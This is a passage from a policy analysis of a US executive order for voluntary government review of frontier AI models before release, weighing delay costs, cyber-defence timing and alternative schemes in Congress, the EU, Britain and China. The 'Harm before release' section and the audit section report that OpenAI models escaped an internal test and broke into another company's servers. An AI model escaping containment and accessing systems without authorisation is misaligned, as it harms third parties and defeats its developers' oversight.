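Early access can distort competition even without favouritism. A frontier model has many uses, so a bank that gets one to check its software can also learn to use it for programming, research or customer service. After a two-month partner phase, it would have a useful lead over a smaller bank that had to wait for the public release. Large companies are easier to justify as partners because they have more money and better security staff, so early access adds to the advantage they already have. Limiting partners to defensive work would reduce the problem, but the developer would have to monitor how they used the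 model.

### What a delay costs developers and customers

For a developer, the direct cost is lost sales. Suppose a new model would earn $300 million a month more than the one it replaces (an invented figure). If its successor arrives on schedule, a 30-day delay costs $300 million, because the model spends one less month on the market. If the successor is also delayed by a month, the developer loses little on this model but pushes back the income from every later one. The cost is smaller if the review overlaps with tests that the developer had to run anyway, as it partly did with GPT-5.6.

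Customers lose the use of a better product for a month, including those who would have used it for cyber defence. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. In the tool's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on public sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, far more than open-source maintainers had patched using reports from the restricted Mythos Preview.

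Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs go through volunteers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that wide release is generally better for security. But most defenders will never be trusted partners, so a delay keeps the model from them as well as from attackers. They can keep using the old model in the meantime, so what they lose is whatever the new one would have found beyond that.

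Uncertainty may harm customers more than the delay. A company that knows a model will arrive on June 7 can schedule its work around that date. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 three days after launch, customers who had just connected it to their products had to change back without knowing how long the suspension would last. A fixed review before release would be easier for them to handle than a sudden ban afterwards. But completing the order's review does not protect a model from export controls, so a sudden ban could still follow.

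### The race with China

The strongest political objection to the order was that it could weaken the American lead in AI. That objection helped stop the signing in May and cut the window from 90 days to 30. Its meaning depends on whether the lead is in research or in sales and use.

Delaying a model's release need not delay research. While officials test a finished model, the developer can continue training the next one, and its researchers can use the finished model in their own work. The review would slow research only if it took up key staff, if lost revenue reduced the money available for computing, or if the framework limits employees' access, as one report suggested. The developer would also have to wait a month to learn how customers use the model, though it can learn some of that from its partners.

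Lost sales are a more realistic concern. A foreign customer who has to wait for an American model may choose a Chinese one, and may not come back. A 30-day wait seems unlikely to drive away a customer who wants the best model available, but losing one who needs something good enough today is more plausible.

A delay can also slow competitors. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation, which requires sending questions to the model, so postponing a release also postpones any copying. This benefit depends on how much rivals rely on distillation, because a delay does not slow their own research.

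### What if attackers can download a similar model?

The value of a delay depends on how soon attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In May, David Sacks estimated that this would take about six months. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some could release them without safeguards against misuse.

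Both forecasts came from parties with an interest in the answer. Sacks used his to argue against reviewing American models, and Anthropic used its forecast to urge defenders to act quickly. Neither was specifically about open-weight models, which are the most worrying case because nobody can control a downloaded copy. The lag among closed American models was much shorter. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it at writing exploits.

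If a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model on a fixed date regardless of what the United States does, delaying the American model protects only against people who would have misused it before that date. The government's window can even reduce the time that partners have to prepare.

The table uses the earlier illustrative repair rates. It assumes that the developer would otherwise have given the model to partners immediately, and that the government finds no flaws during its 30 days. In each pair, the first figure is without the government's window and the second is with it.

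| Time until a downloadable equivalent | Days partners have with the model | Flaws closed, 60-day average | Flaws closed, 330-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 → 60 | 78% → 63% | 24% → 17% |
| 6 months | 180 → 150 | 95% → 92% | 42% → 37% |
| 12 months | 360 → 330 | Over 99% in both cases | 66% → 63% |

If the lag is six months or more, a 30-day government window does little harm to partners. If the lag is three months, the window takes up a third of their preparation time, and agencies would need to find and pass on a good number of flaws to make up for that. Partners and government testers should therefore probably start at the same time in some cases, as they may have done for the Astra launch, judging by OpenAI's description.

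A long lag also weakens the case for a long delay to public release. If defenders have six months before a downloadable model arrives, keeping the American model off the market for all six would protect them most, but would cost six times as much as a one-month delay. Strong safeguards on the public version could provide some of the same protection while ordinary customers used it. This was Anthropic's plan for Fable 5, which it released nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The dispute over Amazon's bypass showed how much that plan depends on whether the safeguards hold.

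As open-weight models close the gap with closed ones, the framework's reported exemption for them becomes harder to defend. Officials could spend a month examining a closed model while a similar open-weight model is already available to download without review.

### Harm before release

Delaying a release cannot prevent harm that happens before the release. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents during testing, before or apart from any release. In OpenAI's case, models escaped an internal test and got into another company's servers. No customer had asked them to attack anything, and a rule about when customers could use the models would not have prevented the incident.

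At most, federal testers who knew of such an incident could check whether the finished model still behaved that way and whether its safeguards would contain it.

A longer wait may increase this kind of risk. The developer's staff can use the model during the review, often with fewer restrictions than customers would face, and the government's tests give the model more opportunities to attack something by mistake. The high-security environment that sources described to Axios should reduce the danger in federal tests, but it would not make the developer's internal use of the model safer unless the same rules applied there.

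The most relevant federal measure so far is the voluntary October guidance on containing AI agents, which applies at the stage when the July incidents happened. Officials could also become involved earlier under the order, which lets developers discuss a model with them while it is still under development. But officials would use those discussions to decide whether the model is covered, and the order does not direct them to check the security of the developer's tests.

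### When is a delay worth its cost?

Whether a 30-day delay prevents more damage than it costs the developer depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. The repair model and the invented figure of $300 million in lost revenue give a rough test. Suppose that releasing an AI model without warning would lead to $1 billion of damage from attacks, and that the damage falls in proportion to the share of flaws that defenders fix before release. If repairs take 60 days on average, 30 days of warning prevents about $390 million of damage, which is more than the lost revenue. If they take 330 days on average, it prevents about $90 million, which is less.

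The case for a delay is therefore strongest when partners have both access to the model and the staff to act on what it finds. There is good evidence that some do. Mozilla wrote repairs quickly, and the hosting companies in IPinfo's study installed repairs quickly. The evidence suggests that volunteer projects and owners who run their own servers are not in that position, and money or technical help would probably do more for them than time.

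A delay also helps only if attackers lack a comparable tool while it lasts. That was plausible when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, because the model's predecessor could barely write exploits. It was much less plausible by the time Fable 5 was suspended, if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could identify the same flaws. A delay makes more sense for a model that can do something new than for one that is slightly better than products already on sale.

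The information also has to stay secret. The PHP and Java leaks are evidence against relying on secrecy, particularly when many organisations share the same information. A larger group of partners can repair more software, but each new partner could also leak a flaw or an attack method. Nobody has published enough about the trusted-partner programmes to show how large the group should be.

The damage that a head start prevents is the least certain part of the calculation. Garrity observes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws credited to Glasswing. That could mean defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time, or that few were dangerous. The clearinghouse could help show which explanation is right by recording, for each serious flaw, when defenders learned of it, when a patch became available, how many systems had installed the patch by the model's public release, and when the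 first attack appeared.

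## How else could governments review models before release?

Order 14409 gives officials no power over a model's release and developers no formal way to contest a decision. Some critics would keep the voluntary scheme and add rules. Others want Congress to require testing, and some of them would also let the government block a model's release. Since September the White House has also promoted audits of the companies themselves. The European Union and China already have binding rules.

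These schemes differ mainly in who tests the models, whether developers must take part, who can stop a release, what the public learns, and how a developer can appeal.

### Repairs to the present scheme

The Federation of American Scientists wants outsiders to check the NSA's work. Under its plan, the Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards behind the evaluations. These centres are non-profit organisations that do long-term technical work for the government. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

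The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation answers the objection that another assessor would add cost and time by pointing out that the centres already have secure buildings and specialist staff. This addresses the added cost better than the added time. A centre could check the benchmark before any model arrived, but examining each model as well would use up part of the thirty days.

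The centres would be less independent of the government. They already work under Pentagon contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could catch a badly designed test, but they would be poorly placed to resist political pressure.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. One set might cover companies that maintain hospital software, so that a small supplier could see whether it qualified.

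De Mooy concentrates on the developer's rights. Her closed list of five outcomes, from release to restriction under a named law, would give a developer a definite decision to challenge. Officials would have to explain their evidence, reasoning and the standard they applied, withholding only narrowly defined secrets, and state how the developer could get a restriction lifted. The developer could also appeal to a different government authority.

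If these rules had applied to GPT-5.6 in June, officials would have had to record the limit of about 20 companies as a formal decision and give reasons. OpenAI could then have appealed the decision instead of having to either accept it or dispute it publicly.

De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and promptly tell the public about any restriction. If the reviewing agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless legislators renewed it.

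The main weakness of all these repairs is that a developer with a dangerous model could still skip the review. Formal decisions might also make the scheme look more like the licensing system that the order rules out. The President could adopt most of the repairs without Congress, though a later President could remove them just as easily. Clear terms might also persuade more companies to volunteer.

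### Compulsory tests without a veto

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI proposed a stricter system in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

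The law would set a deadline, after which the developer could release the model even if CAISI had not finished testing it. It would also define when an updated version needs another test, which the order does not do. Companies could share the model with other testers before or during CAISI's evaluation, so British testers would not have to wait for CAISI.

The plan includes no veto, so it relies on publicity. Customers would know if a developer ignored a serious finding, and the developer might also have to answer for it in court, since OpenAI opposes blanket legal protection for companies whose models cause severe harm. Under the present scheme, the same finding could stay secret.

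According to Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, former White House adviser Dean Ball thought the plan reasonable. Ball thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would avoid a licensing regime, whereas the order's secrecy makes one more likely. Outsiders can see whether a civilian tester is asking for more than the law allows, which is much harder when the process is classified.

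The difficulty is CAISI's capacity to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement has force only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. In the spring, developers were releasing models at a rate of about 24 a year. As an invented example, if CAISI could properly test ten of those, the other 14 would be released without a finished evaluation.

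OpenAI proposes building up the centre first, with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computing, and adding the duty later. That is sensible, but a duty that begins only when an agency is ready could be postponed for years if Congress does not fund the agency.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the plan. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. The plan limits the advantage to large companies by covering only the most capable systems. The exclusion of Chinese models is partly deliberate, since OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. That rule would give a Chinese developer a reason to submit a model even if American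 law could not force it to.

### A power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his June 10 essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". He wanted compulsory tests by qualified outside organisations in four areas: cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other risks. The tests would apply to models above a computing threshold, according to a summary from Fudan University. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw one already on sale.

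Amodei wants an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before manufacturers can sell the planes, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But AI models are harder to certify than aircraft. Aviation engineers have decades of crash data and can load a wing until it breaks, while AI testers have no comparable way to show that a model is safe. The agency would therefore need a rule for how much doubt to accept, and a vague rule would leave officials a lot of discretion.

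Rozenshtein quotes Amodei as wanting protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which he had good reason to ask for given his company's dispute with the Pentagon.

Officials showed with Fable 5, two days after the essay appeared, that they can stop a model without a law written for the purpose. A statute with clear limits could therefore leave developers better protected than they are now, provided it also closed off the other routes. Critics can still argue that no protections would be enough, and that an administration hostile to a company would find a technical reason to block its model.

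Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would also be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its own dominance. A computing threshold would spare most small companies. It would still burden a new competitor with enough money to train a very large model but little experience with regulators.

### What Congress is considering

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the proposals for compulsory review. The best known was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment in June. It was never introduced under that name, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) still described it as a discussion draft on November 29.

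The draft combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state AI laws, which 203 state legislators opposed in a joint letter. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its limits on state laws.

Its frontier provisions developed into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

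Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the July version. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size:

- **All frontier developers** must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time they deploy it.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
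- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire a licensed verifier that can see their unredacted records at any time.

The higher levels require both revenue and spending, so a new company that spent $20 billion on AI but had almost no sales would have only the basic duties.

The bill's strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. The bill does not require the government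 to test each model before release.

In the dispute over Fable 5, these rules would have required Commerce to state its evidence and the conditions for lifting the suspension. The bill also makes such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But a provisional order could have lasted more than twice as long as the 18 days of export controls, and officials might still have used export law by claiming a different ground, such as foreign military intelligence.

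Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her November 19 version would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Any version that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

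Senate leaders discussed a different plan in September. Under the plan, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

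An older Senate bill, introduced in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to licensing. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that companies would be barred from deploying an advanced system until they complied.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, wants to ban companies from releasing a new model until they show that its safeguards would stop people from using it to plan terrorist attacks. She also wants companies to tell the police about anyone who tries to use their models this way. In an NHPR interview, *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she promised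 early hearings and said Democrats would combine several committees' work into one AI package.

Hassan based her proposal on GAO's chatbot tests, which also show how hard her standard would be to meet. Probably no current model could be released if its safeguards had to stop every determined user. A workable law might instead specify how long safeguards must hold up against skilled testers, or how much more help a model may give than an ordinary internet search.

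Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed continuous testing by government and independent experts, with audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas a final bill would include.

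A strict law would also be hard to pass. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

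State laws give some idea of what could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. This suggests that requirements for audits and incident reports are more likely to pass than a bill letting the government block models.

### Auditing a company instead of testing a model

The White House prefers audits too, but without a law. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

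1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keeps them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

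The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

On December 3 the White House announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

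Auditing a company's controls is different from testing its model. Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing any model that writes more than 50 working exploits in a certain test unless extra filters are in place. An auditor would read the test records, interview staff and check that the filters were switched on before launch, while a tester would run the model and try to get past the filters.

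The company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model, because its limit of 50 might be too high or its test too easy. Under the accord, the outside auditor checks whether controls are working "as intended", and the company decides what they are meant to do. The model could also pass a government test even if the company was careless about who could copy its weights.

Audits are better suited to the period before a government review begins. For example, an auditor examining how OpenAI isolated its tests might have noticed the weakness before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Federal testers who received the finished model weeks later would have had no reason to look for it.

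Under OpenAI's plan, large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed the rules. Organisations certified by CAISI would separately examine technical matters, such as the security of models in internal use.

The obvious objection to the accord is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that no independent market for such audits exists yet, so the government should do them first and hand them over gradually, while keeping the power to step in. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent.

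Supporters can reply that private auditors can start now, while Congress debates, and that companies pay for their own financial audits too. But financial auditors work under binding standards and can face penalties for bad work. Unlike the accord, the FRONTIER Act would create similar safeguards by licensing verifiers, prohibiting material misrepresentations in their reports and having GAO report each year on their independence from the industry.

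Trump's endorsement of outside auditors was still a change. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's former adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, and protect the model from theft. After release, it must keep managing the risks and report serious incidents.

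The developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch. Under a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, the developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. Under the code, the developer should also generally involve outside evaluators.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

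Critics can fairly object that developers do most of the testing themselves, and that the Commission will usually step in only after release, when it is too late to recall downloaded weights. But the developers' duties apply before release, and violating them can bring a large fine. The duties also cover open-weight models that pose systemic risk, which the American framework reportedly leaves out.

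Britain has no equivalent duty, and UK AISI cannot block a release. The institute relies on voluntary agreements, a weakness that became clear in September, when it reportedly lost early access to some American models. Still, it has published far more about what recent models can do than the American agencies have, and developers have often given it access without being legally required to, probably because its tests are useful to them.

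China's rules, in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI services for the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Before launch, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice, a service cannot open to the public until officials accept the filing. The regulator publishes lists of registered services.

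The assessment deals largely with a service's output. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, providers had to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and show that it refused at least 95% of them. The model also had to refuse no more than 5% of a second set of harmless questions, so a provider could not pass by blocking everything.

The Chinese system has two serious faults as a template for reviewing dangerous abilities. Much of its effort goes into political censorship, and it does not apply to developers that offer no service to the public in China, so it may miss a model that a company uses only internally. However, China has registered hundreds of services and its AI industry has kept growing. This is some evidence that a compulsory check before launch need not stop development, though checking a chatbot's answers is much easier than testing a model on a simulated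 company network.

### The schemes compared

The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Scheme | Who tests | Compulsory? | Who can stop a release | What the public learns | How a developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Federal agencies | No | Nobody, under the order itself | Nothing guaranteed | No route provided |
| The order with repairs from the Federation of American Scientists and De Mooy | Federal agencies, with research centres checking the standards | No | Officials who can name a separate legal power | Partner criteria, yearly statistics and notice of restrictions | To another government authority, with written reasons |
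| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | Yes, for the most capable models | Nobody | The findings and the developer's response | Little need, since it can reject the recommendations |
| Amodei's plan | Qualified outside organisations | Yes, above a computing threshold | A government agency | Disclosures by the developer | Protections against arbitrary decisions |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with licensed verifiers for the very largest | Yes | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Model reports and redacted audits | Fast hearing, then federal court |
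| White House Accord | The company and its outside auditor | No | The company | No publication required | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can run its own tests | Yes | The Commission, usually after release | A summary of training data; risk reports go to the Commission | EU courts |
| Britain | UK AISI | No | Nobody | Selected findings | Not applicable |
| China | The provider, with checks by the regulator | Yes, for public services | The internet regulator | Lists of registered services | No special route in these rules |
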